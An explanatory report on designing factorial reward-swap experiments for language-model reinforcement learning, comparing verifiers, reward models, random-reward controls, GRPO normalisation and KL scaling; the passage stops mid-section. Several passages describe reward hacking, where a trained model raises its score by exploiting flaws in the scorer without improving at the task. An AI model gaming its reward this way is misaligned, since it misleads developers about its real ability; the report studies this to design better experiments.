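# Swapping the reward source while keeping the training algorithm fixed: factorial experiments with verifiers and reward models

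## Verifiers, reward models and the training loop they share

Developers first train a language model to predict the text in a very large body of writing (pretraining), then usually train it on examples of good answers to requests (supervised fine-tuning), and then often train it further by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

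Two kinds of scoring procedure are common. A verifier is a program or model that checks a response against a reference answer, a test or a rule, and usually returns 1 or 0. A reward model is a network trained to give a response a continuous score, most often to predict which responses a judge would prefer. A reward-swap experiment trains the same starting model several times with the same algorithm and prompts, changing only the scoring procedure. Each run is an arm of the experiment. In a factorial version with two reward sources, some arms use one source alone, one uses both, and one uses neither.

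### One pass through the loop

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and sixteen people share them equally. The correct answer is 6 cookies per person.

The trainer gives this prompt to the model and samples, say, eight responses. Sampling is random, so the responses differ, and perhaps two of them reach 6. The scoring procedure gives each response a number. The algorithm then turns the eight numbers into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each response scored than some baseline. A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in that response, and a negative advantage lowers it. The trainer does this for a batch of prompts, updates the weights, and samples again from the slightly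 changed model.

A loop like this will exploit whatever raises the score, including flaws in the scoring. Raising the reward without doing the task better is known as reward hacking. The usual brake is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) With the penalty included, the training objective is

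$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

where x is the prompt, y a response, π_θ the model in training, π_ref the reference model and r the reward. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, a larger β keeps the model near its starting point and a smaller one gives the optimiser more room to chase reward.

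The scoring procedure appears in this formula only once, as r(x, y), so a trainer can replace one scoring function with another and leave the rest unchanged. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) presented their method in *Tülu 3* as such a replacement. They kept the objective used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) but replaced the reward model with a verification function, and called the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The function returned 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise; they chose the value 10 after pilot runs and did not tune it further.

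### How each source arrives at a number

For GSM8K, the Tülu 3 verifier extracts the final number from the response and compares it with the reference answer. For prompts that ask the model to obey a formatting rule, the team wrote a separate checking function for each type of rule. None of these checks is learned, and they can make mistakes. If the reference answer is 6, a response that ends "so everyone gets half a dozen" is right, but a checker that looks for the last number will probably find an earlier one and return 0. Cobbe and colleagues pointed out that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning, and a check of the final answer alone counts those as correct. A verifier also needs a reference answer or a test to check against. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give this as the main limit on where verifiers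 apply, along with the sparse feedback from a single verdict at the end of a long solution.

A reward model can score a response without a reference answer, but it must first be trained on data, typically preference pairs in which a person or another model has marked one of two responses to the same prompt as better. For Tülu 3, the team sampled four responses per prompt from a pool of models and had GPT-4o rate each from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. They used the response with the highest average as the chosen one and drew the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. "Better" in such a pair therefore reflects several qualities, only one of which is correctness.

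The standard way to learn from pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability of preferring one response equal to the logistic function σ of the difference between the two scores. Training minimises the negative log of the probability that this rule gives to the judge's actual choice:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

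with y_c the chosen and y_r the rejected response. If the network scores the two equally, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. The network itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that reads the internal state at the last token and outputs one number.

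The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. A score of 3 is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to that prompt.

A correctness classifier is also a trained network, but it learns from single responses, each labelled correct or incorrect. With z = 1 for correct and z = 0 for incorrect, and p the network's output, the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy of a yes-or-no classifier:

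$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} = -\big[\,z\log p + (1-z)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

Here the output is meaningful on its own, because p estimates the probability that the response is correct. To build an early verifier, Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model on GSM8K, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a second network for one pass over the labelled solutions. By default, this second network predicts correctness after every token, because that version eventually did better than one that judged only complete solutions. Lambert notes that a network trained with the pairwise loss above, on pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, is still a Bradley–Terry model, even though its labels came from checking answers.

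Papers use these terms inconsistently. Cobbe and colleagues called their trained network a "verifier", and Liu and colleagues note that people often use "verifier model" for reward models in general. Many papers use "outcome reward model" for a network that predicts whether a solution is correct, to distinguish it from a process reward model, which scores each step. In this report, a verifier always has something to check against, and a network that predicts correctness without a reference is a correctness classifier.

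### From scores to advantages

PPO (proximal policy optimization) usually gets its baseline from a second trained network, the value model, which predicts at each point in a response how much reward is still to come. Write V(s_t) for the prediction after the prompt and the tokens before position t, and r_t for the reward at token t. With no discounting of later rewards, the usual estimate of the advantage is

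$$A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^{l}\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

where λ sets how much the estimate relies on the value model; Lambert and colleagues used 0.95. At λ = 1 the sum collapses to something simple, the reward that actually followed minus the reward that the value model expected. In the common set-up the response's score arrives at the last token, and every token also carries a small KL charge, −β log(π_θ/π_ref), inside its own r_t.

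PPO then limits the size of the step. Let ρ_t be the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the trainer sampled it. The algorithm maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

averaged over tokens. With ε = 0.2, once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more probable than it was at sampling, it gets no further push from that batch.

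The value model is typically about as large as the model in training, which makes it expensive, and it has to learn token-by-token predictions from a score that arrives only at the end. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization) to do without it. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, samples a group of G responses to each prompt, and uses the group's own average as the baseline:

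$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

When each response gets a single reward, every token in response i receives the same advantage. The original version adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term, so the penalty does not affect the advantage calculation.

In the cookie problem, two of the eight responses are correct, so the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(2·6)/8 ≈ 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each incorrect one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The positive and negative weights balance, since 2 × 1.73 and 6 × 0.58 both come to about 3.46. (Software that computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in the denominator gives +1.62 and −0.54 instead.) A correct response gets more weight when successes are rare. A single success among eight would get +2.65, against −0.38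 for each failure, while an even split gives +1 and −1. A verifier that returns 10 for a correct answer produces the same advantages as one that returns 1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

If all eight responses are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. Such a zero-variance group contributes no gradient in GRPO, apart from any KL term. Implementations differ in how they handle the division by zero. *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the denominator, which leaves the advantages at zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) follows a variant called DAPO and trains only on groups with at least one correct and one incorrect response.

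Zero-variance groups are common. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that a group of G attempts has zero variance is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For p = 0.25 and G = 8 that is about 10%, but it is much higher for very easy and very hard prompts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to one 8-billion-parameter model's recorded solve rates on 215,608 math problems. At G = 8, 44% of groups would have zero variance. Even at G = 64 the figure is 17%, partly because the model had solved some of the problems in all 64 recorded attempts and others in none. These figures are calculated from fixed solve rates, not measured during training, and the share will change as a model improves.

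When a reward model replaces the verifier, the scores are continuous and almost never tie exactly. Suppose all eight answers to the cookie problem are wrong, and a reward model scores seven of them 0.10 and the eighth 0.11, perhaps because its layout is neater. Despite the tiny difference in score, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a verifier would give a single correct answer among seven failures. A verifier would score all eight of these wrong answers the same, so the same formula would produce no update. Whether the reward model's update is useful guidance or noise depends on what the model has learned to reward.

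PPO behaves differently again on the same prompt. If its value model predicted a reward of 0.25 and all eight responses earn 0, all eight get negative advantages and the policy still updates. The choice of algorithm therefore partly determines which prompts change the policy, which is one reason to hold the algorithm fixed while the reward changes.

DPO (direct preference optimization) leaves out most of the loop. It takes preference pairs and trains the model on them directly, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Its loss has the Bradley–Terry form, with β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) in the place of the reward-model score:

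$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

DPO training raises the probability of the chosen response, relative to the reference model, and lowers that of the rejected one. Its appeal is that it needs less compute. In one comparison by Lambert and colleagues, DPO took about 4 hours on one machine, while PPO with a reward model took about 28 hours on two and ended with slightly lower average scores. They had not tuned the reward model, so the comparison is better evidence about compute than about which method is better.

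### Why finished models do not settle the matter

Published recipes rarely change one thing at a time. The data, order of stages and rewards all changed together across the recipes Lambert traces from InstructGPT through Tülu 3 to DeepSeek-R1. InstructGPT used PPO against a reward model trained on human preferences. Tülu 3 used DPO on preference pairs, then PPO against verifiers. DeepSeek-R1 used large-scale training on checkable problems first and added preference rewards in a later mixed stage.

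The largest Tülu 3 model shows the difficulty within a single project. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, it scored 63.4% after supervised fine-tuning, 59.9% after the DPO stage and 67.3% after the verifier stage. The final gain of 7.4 points cannot be credited to the verifier with confidence, because that stage also replaced DPO with PPO and a fixed set of pairs with fresh samples from the model, used prompts with checkable answers, and added more training. Comparing a PPO run on a reward model with a PPO run on a verifier would remove some of these differences, though in Tülu 3 even those two runs had different settings.

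Researchers also tend to choose the algorithm, reward source and KL penalty in conventional combinations, which makes their effects harder to separate. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) pairs GRPO with a rule-based verifier and omits the KL penalty, and *Reasoning Curriculum* likewise rewards only correctness and omits the penalty. The classic preference recipe combines PPO, a reward model and the penalty. Neither combination is necessary, since *DeepSeekMath* first ran GRPO with a reward model and Tülu 3 ran PPO with a verifier.

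*DeepSeekMath* describes the update in each of these methods in terms of a data source, a reward function and an algorithm that turns the reward into a weight on each token. A reward-swap experiment changes the reward function and keeps the algorithm and the prompts fixed. The sampled responses will still diverge, since each arm soon trains on its own model's output, but that divergence results from the reward and is part of the effect under study. The experiment can therefore test whether the reward causes the differences between a model trained on checked answers and one trained on preferences. Comparing finished models leaves this open, because their algorithms, data and tuning differ along with the reward.

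## Choosing the arms: verifier, reward model, both and neither

Statisticians call the four-arm version of a reward-swap experiment a two-by-two factorial design, because each of two factors (the verifier and the reward model) is either off or on, and every combination gets its own arm. Write Y for an arm's score on some test. The first subscript is 1 if the verifier is on, and the second is 1 if the reward model is on. These scores are invented:

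| | Reward model off | Reward model on |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier off | Y₀₀ = 50 | Y₀₁ = 56 |
| Verifier on | Y₁₀ = 58 | Y₁₁ = 60 |

### Simple effects, main effects and the interaction

A simple effect is the difference one source makes while the other stays off or on. Adding the verifier raises the score by 8 points without the reward model (58 − 50) and by 4 with it (60 − 56). Adding the reward model raises it by 6 points without the verifier and by 2 with it. The main effect of a source is the average of its two simple effects, which is 6 points for the verifier and 4 for the reward model.

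The interaction is the amount by which the effect of one source changes when the other is present:

$$Y_{11}-Y_{10}-Y_{01}+Y_{00}=60-58-56+50=-4$$

The result is the same from either side, since the verifier's effect drops from 8 to 4 and the reward model's from 6 to 2. Put another way, if the two effects simply added up, the combined arm would score 50 + 8 + 6 = 64, and it actually scores 4 points less. (Some textbooks halve this quantity, so check the definition before comparing published interactions.)

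The relevant number depends on the decision. A team that already trains with a verifier and is deciding whether to add a reward model needs the simple effect of 2 points, not the main effect of 4. A team that can use only one source needs Y₁₀ − Y₀₁, which is also 2 here. Main effects are a good summary when the interaction is small, but when it is large, the average may not describe a source's effect well either with or without the other source.

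A negative interaction suggests that the two sources reward much the same improvements, but it can also arise because a model near the top of the test has less room to improve. Suppose the untrained model scores 80 out of 100, each source alone raises the score to 90, and both together raise it to 95. The interaction is −5 points. Yet each source halves the error rate whether or not the other is present, so there is no interaction when the effect is measured as a proportional reduction in errors.

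Leaving out an arm makes some of these comparisons impossible:

- Without "neither", the experimenter can still see which source does better alone and what each adds to the other, but cannot calculate a main effect or the interaction.
- Without "both", predicting the combination means assuming that the effects add up, which here gives 64 instead of 60.
- Without the reward model alone, the experimenter learns that the reward model adds 2 points to the verifier, but not whether it is a weak signal or a good one that overlaps with the verifier.

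### Changing one thing at a time

The more common approach is to vary one factor, keep the best setting, and move on to the next. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used it in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* to study four parts of preference training: the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model, and the prompts used in PPO. Starting from a 13-billion-parameter model, they ran DPO on 14 preference datasets and found that one version of UltraFeedback gave the best average. They then compared DPO with PPO on five of the datasets, tried larger and more broadly trained reward models in PPO, and finally varied the prompts. This was a reasonable way to find a good recipe, because testing every combination would have taken far more runs.

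Adding the reward sources one at a time is a worse way to divide the credit, because each source's measured gain depends on the order. In the invented example, adding the verifier first gives a gain of 8 points for the verifier and 2 for the reward model. Adding the reward model first gives 6 points for the reward model and 4 for the verifier. Both orders end at 60, but whichever source is added first appears to contribute more.

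Ivison and colleagues did cross two factors in some experiments, and the effect of one factor depended on the other. Moving from a 13-billion to a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised GSM8K accuracy from 53.0% to 58.0% when the reward model was trained on UltraFeedback alone, but only from 51.0% to 51.5% when it was trained on a wider mixture. Coding scores across the five datasets ranged from 39.0 to 45.9 under DPO, but only from 45.6 to 47.7 under PPO. Testing the datasets with DPO alone would therefore have overstated how much the choice of data mattered for coding under PPO.

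A factorial design also uses every run to estimate both main effects. With 12 runs, three in each of the four arms, the verifier's main effect compares the six runs with a verifier to the six without. The reward model's main effect compares the same 12 runs, grouped by whether they used a reward model. With only three arms (neither, verifier, reward model), 12 runs give four per arm, so each comparison is four against four. Comparing six against six would take 18 runs, and the design still couldn't estimate the interaction. Each run in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) took about 24 hours on eight A100 GPUs, so six extra runs of that size would take about 1,150 GPU-hours. The saving applies only to main effects. A simple effect still compares three runs with three, and the estimate of the interaction is noisier than that.

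### What to run when both sources are off

GRPO needs a reward for every response, so an experimenter who switches off both sources must still define the "neither" arm. It could be the untrained starting model, a training run with a constant reward, or a training run with a random one. The choice directly affects the interaction. With the other three invented scores fixed, the interaction equals Y₀₀ − 54, where Y₀₀ is the "neither" score. A score of 50 gives −4, but a control run that drifted up to 57 would give +3, and two overlapping signals would appear to reinforce each other.

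The untrained model takes the least compute, but its score can depend heavily on the evaluation prompt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, solved 49.4% of MATH-500 (a 500-problem subset of the MATH benchmark) with its default prompt. When Shao and colleagues made its answers start with "Let's solve this using Python", it solved 64.4% without further training. In the blog post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the team reported a 19.4% improvement from a prompt unrelated to the task. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise the baselines in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and argue that a trained model should at least beat the starting model with ordinary few-shot prompting (a prompt that includes some worked examples). A better prompt might also raise the trained model's score, and testing this requires scoring every arm, including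 the untrained one, with the same set of prompts.

A constant reward gives every group zero reward variance, so GRPO has no reward gradient. Shao and colleagues gave every response a reward of 0 and, as expected, the model did not change. A full GRPO run with a constant reward therefore uses a lot of compute to reproduce the starting model, but a short run is a useful test of the code. If the model changes, the cause is something other than the reward, such as an entropy bonus or weight decay. Under PPO, the model can still change until the value model has learned to predict the constant.

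A random reward gives each response a 1 with some fixed probability, regardless of its content. In the cookie problem, an answer of 9 is as likely to get a 1 as the correct answer of 6. With groups of eight responses and a probability of one half, all the rewards match in only about 0.8% of groups, so nearly every prompt produces an update. But the expected advantage of any given response is zero, so one would naively expect the model to change without getting better.

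### Random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math and other models

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using 16 responses per prompt and no KL penalty, and changed only the reward. According to the latest version of their paper, from February 2026, MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and by 29.1 points with a verifier that checked answers against the correct ones. Early posts give other figures, such as the 15.8 and 24.6 points in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, written by one of the paper's co-authors.

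In a two-by-two design, the verifier's simple effect is 29.1 points if the "neither" arm is the untrained model and 7.7 points if it is the random-reward run, using the same verifier runs in both calculations.

Other poor rewards also improved this model's score. In the first version of the paper, rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label added 24.1 points, and rewarding any response that put something in an answer box added 13.8. But Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed about the same or got worse with random rewards. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained little from poor rewards on the 2025 AIME (a hard American school mathematics competition), whose questions are newer than the model's training data. The correct-answer reward did clearly better there than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

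### Why a random reward can raise the score

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping. Without it, the random updates cancel on average. With ε = 0.2, clipping stops a token's probability from rising past 1.2 times its previous value. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches that limit at 0.024, but one at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02, which is impossible. On this account, clipping holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones, so training on random rewards gradually strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

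Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it could not run the code. Of those responses, 60.9% were correct, against 28.0% of the rest. Random-reward training eventually raised the share with code to as high as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the overall score by 10 points to about 59.5%, which accounts for roughly half of the reported improvement. So the habit of writing code probably matters a lot, but something else must have improved too. One version of OLMo 2 wrote code in 98% of its responses but was less accurate with it than without it (21.0% against 40.0%), so strengthening the same habit in that model would not help.

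Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping explanation. In their runs on the same model, clipping was active for at most 0.2% of tokens. The model often improved with clipping off and sometimes got worse with it on. Shao and colleagues found no robust gain without clipping, but some of their unclipped seeds also did well. I doubt that clipping is the full explanation.

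Chen and colleagues' own explanation is that bad rewards harm stronger models less. Suppose n of the G responses to a prompt are correct. After the group mean is subtracted, the correct responses get a total reward of n(G − n)/G from a perfect verifier. Their paper shows that random rewards lose exactly this amount on average. With 16 responses, the loss is 4 when eight are correct and 3 when twelve are. But the second loss is smaller only because the verifier's total reward is smaller, and the expected push towards correct answers under random rewards is zero in both cases. The argument explains why the stronger models had steadier training curves better than it explains why the curves went up.

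Benchmark contamination, meaning that test problems leaked into the pretraining data, is another possible explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, cites a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the MATH-500 benchmark after seeing 60% of each problem. Llama 3.1 8B reconstructed only 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that training on spurious rewards makes Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of working them out.

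Chen and colleagues reply that random rewards also helped a Llama model distilled from a stronger reasoning model, while a smaller and possibly contaminated Qwen2.5-Math model did not gain in the same way. But they also note that the Llama model's base model and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, which makes the Llama result weaker evidence.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoid leaked answers by using synthetic arithmetic problems. In 16 paired runs, they trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining and the other from shortly afterwards, when the model's developers had begun adding more task-focused data. On responses from the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. On responses from the later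 checkpoint, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9. Recall of particular test answers cannot easily explain the difference between the checkpoints, and neither can the quality of the responses, since both trained on the same ones, but familiarity with this type of problem still could.

Individual runs vary widely around the averages. In the condition with a mean gain of 4.5 points, the best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues saw similar instability on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where random-reward GRPO improved the model with one seed and damaged it with another. RLOO and REBEL, two algorithms that follow the policy gradient more closely, produced little change. *Checking the Checkers* leaves the cause open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. Whatever the cause, a single random-reward run is not an adequate control.

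### Matching the control to the question

The untrained model is the right "neither" arm for measuring how much a whole training recipe improves a model, provided that it gets a fair prompt. Someone deciding whether to deploy the trained model doesn't need to know whether a gain came from the reward's information or from a side effect of the optimiser.

A random reward is a better control than the untrained model for testing whether the information in the reward caused the gain. The random-reward arm should have the same clipping, KL penalty, number of steps and number of seeds as the other arms. It is also the better choice of Y₀₀ for the interaction. If Y₀₀ is the untrained model's score, a gain that any reward would have produced is counted twice across the two single-source arms but only once in the combined arm, which alone can make the interaction negative. Measuring the untrained model's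 score takes almost no extra compute, so it makes sense to report the interaction against both baselines.

Unlike a verifier, a coin flip almost never gives every response in a group the same reward. Shuffling the verifier's rewards among the responses to each prompt would fix this. A group with two correct responses would still have two 1s, probably on the wrong responses, and a group with none would still produce no update.

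An untrained network is another possible control for a reward model. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) rewarded a small Qwen model for writing responses to which a second model assigned high probability, and tested it on open-ended instructions. When the second model had random weights, the trained model beat its starting point in 55.8% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. Every trained scorer did better, and the best reached 70.0%. Unlike a coin flip, a network with random weights always gives the same text the same score, so it can push the model steadily in some arbitrary direction. It therefore controls for the effect of optimising any consistent score.

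Qwen2.5-Math remains an atypical model even with these controls. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends both random-reward baselines and tests on several model families. A four-arm experiment on Qwen2.5-Math alone could measure the interaction between the verifier and the reward model precisely, but the estimate could still be wrong for Llama or OLMo.

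## Keeping everything but the reward the same

The Tülu 3 project ran PPO against a reward model and also against a verifier, so its runs look like two arms of a reward-swap experiment. They were never meant as one. Lambert and colleagues used the reward-model runs to compare PPO with DPO, and the verifier runs to develop their final training stage. The settings differed in several ways besides the reward:

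| Setting | Reward-model runs | Verifier runs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | From the preference data | With checkable answers |
| Sampled responses | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Passes over each batch | 1 | 4 |
| Response limit (tokens) | 1,024 | 2,048 (1,024 for GSM8K alone) |
| KL coefficients tried | Four, from 0.01 to 0.05 | Four, from 0.01 to 0.1 |

With 224 responses in a batch, the reward-model runs made about 1,340 updates and the verifier runs about 1,790. The verifier runs used a third as many fresh responses but made a third more updates. The extra passes also make clipping possible, because the probability ratio is 1 on the first pass over a batch and can reach the clipping limit only on later passes. If a verifier run performed better, any of these differences could have contributed.

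### A checklist of ten settings

An experimenter should go through these settings before the first run:

- Starting checkpoint. Every arm should start from the same weights and use them as the frozen reference for the KL penalty. When Lambert and colleagues trained on GSM8K from a weaker checkpoint, the model reached the same verifier reward as one from a stronger checkpoint, but moved further from its starting point to get there. The stronger start usually gave better test scores. If the shared checkpoint has already been through DPO, preference data has influenced every arm, and the reward model may have less left to add.
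- Prompts. Every arm needs the same prompts, in the same order and with the same template. The verifier limits the choice to prompts with checkable answers, so the results may not hold for open-ended requests. These prompts may also suit the reward model badly. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, left instruction-following prompts out of their reward-model stage because the reward model could not reliably judge complex constraints.
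- Samples per prompt. In GRPO, the group size affects both the baseline and the largest possible advantage. A single success gets an advantage of √(G − 1), which is 2 in a group of 5 and 7.9 in a group of 64. Rufus-Air used groups of 5 in its reward-model stage and 64 in its coding stage.
- Update count. Fix the number of sampled responses and the number of gradient steps, since either can match while the other differs.
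- Learning rate. A higher rate moves the model further per update. The schedule must match too. If the rate falls linearly to zero, a run planned for 100,000 responses has lost half its rate after 50,000, while a run planned for 300,000 has lost only a sixth.
- KL coefficient. Use the same value, and put the penalty in the same place (inside the reward or as a separate loss term). Even then, it may restrain some arms more than others.
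- Length and format penalties. These are part of the reward, so a penalty in only one arm is a second change.
- Filtering of prompts. Dropping or replacing prompts during training changes what the model trains on and how many prompts contribute to each update.
- Value model. In PPO, its starting weights can carry information from a reward source that the arm is supposed to lack.
- Stopping rule. The more checkpoints an experimenter can choose from, the better the best one will look by chance. For the final 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, the team evaluated every 100 steps and picked the checkpoint with the best overall performance on MATH and IFEval (a test of checkable instructions). The verifier had trained the model on both kinds of task, so this rule would favour the verifier arm in a reward swap. A final step fixed in advance is simpler and fairer, though one arm may be past its best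 by then.

Using the same settings cannot make up for different starting checkpoints. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applied the same GRPO settings to two checkpoints fine-tuned on different data, and the share of correct answers fell to 2.2% for one and 0.5% for the other. The paper does not attribute either result to the checkpoint's initial mix of behaviours alone, because the fine-tuning data also changed how the model's weights respond to updates.

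Batch size, sampling temperature and token limit also need to be the same in every arm, which copying a configuration file ensures. Settings that have the same value in each arm but different effects are harder to control.

### The same KL coefficient can restrain one arm more

The effect of the KL coefficient β depends on the size of the reward. The policy that maximises the training objective is

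$$\pi^*(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Only the ratio r/β appears, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

Suppose a model solves the cookie problem 25% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 3, and β is 0.05. A reward model scores every correct answer 0.1 higher than every incorrect one. At the optimum, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of e^(0.1/0.05) = e² ≈ 7.4, raising the solve rate to 71%. A verifier that returns 1 or 0 multiplies the odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the KL penalty barely limits the solve rate. Real runs stop well short of the optimum, but the same difference in reward scale affects each update. An experimenter could easily conclude that the reward model was bad at recognising correct answers, although in this example it ranks them perfectly.

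The Tülu 3 verifier returned 10 for a correct answer, so a β of 0.05 restrained the model about as much as 0.005 would with a verifier that returned 1. Anyone who copies the coefficient but uses a reward of 1 gets a penalty ten times as strong relative to the reward. Like many PPO implementations, the one used for Tülu 3 also normalised the advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This does not solve the problem, because the KL penalty is already part of the reward by then, and the division scales both by the same factor.

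GRPO in its original form avoids this problem because its advantages don't depend on the reward's scale or include the KL penalty. But the KL term still acts on every group, while the reward acts only on groups whose scores differ. If a verifier gives every response the same score in many groups, the penalty has more influence in that arm than in a reward-model arm with the same coefficient.

Reward scale can also distort the interaction in a four-arm experiment. Suppose the second reward source is an exact copy of the verifier, and the combined arm adds the two scores. Under PPO, the combined arm behaves like the verifier arm with β cut in half. If a weaker penalty helps, the copy will appear to add something even though it contains no new information. Averaging the scores fixes this for exact copies, but it reduces the spread by about 30% for two unrelated sources with equal spread.

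A practical fix is to sample responses from the starting model, score them with each arm's reward, and rescale the rewards so that their average standard deviation within a group is the same in every arm, including the combined one. This removes the tenfold differences in spread, although the arms match only at the start because the spread will change as each model learns.

### Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences

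Suppose a reward model scores four responses 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49. The mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation is about 0.0071, so GRPO gives them advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Scores of 0.90, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.10 would give the same advantages. If all four responses are wrong, a verifier scores each of them zero. The same code then makes a full-sized update in the reward-model arm, based on score differences of 0.01, and no update in the verifier arm.

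*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, GRPO's division by the standard deviation leaves only which response scored higher. A reward model that scores two responses 0.51 and 0.50 therefore produces the same update as a verifier that scores them 1 and 0.

Magnifying small differences in score is harmless if they reflect real differences in quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as the response's true quality plus random error. When the responses in a group are about equally good, most of the spread in their scores is error, and dividing by the group's standard deviation turns that error into advantages of ordinary size. In the paper's experiments with a Bradley–Terry reward model, removing the division improved the quality and diversity of the responses. With sparse,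 noise-free rewards, removing it made little difference. If the same holds in a reward-swap experiment, keeping the division in both arms will put the reward-model arm at a disadvantage.

Research on image generation has found the same problem. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls it "illusory advantage". A reward model gives similar images nearly identical scores, and normalising the differences then leads the generator to exploit the reward model's flaws. *Pref-GRPO* instead compares the images in pairs and uses each image's win rate as the reward. In *GARDO* (2025), removing the standard deviation from the normalisation also reduced reward hacking, without the need to compare every pair.

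The obvious remedy in a reward-swap experiment is to turn the division off in every arm. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) and *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* both use unnormalised advantages for their main comparisons. The reward's scale then matters again, so the experimenter has to rescale the scores. Turning the division off also affects the verifier arm, because the division gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always or almost never solves. Neither version of GRPO is neutral between the two reward sources, so running both arms with and without the division would show whether their ranking depends on this choice.

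### Penalties have to match too

In both sets of Tülu 3 runs, any response that reached the token limit without finishing got a reward of −10. With a verifier that returns 10 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this puts an unfinished response 10 points below a wrong answer, the same as the gap between wrong and correct. With a reward model, the effect of the −10 depends on the range of the model's scores.

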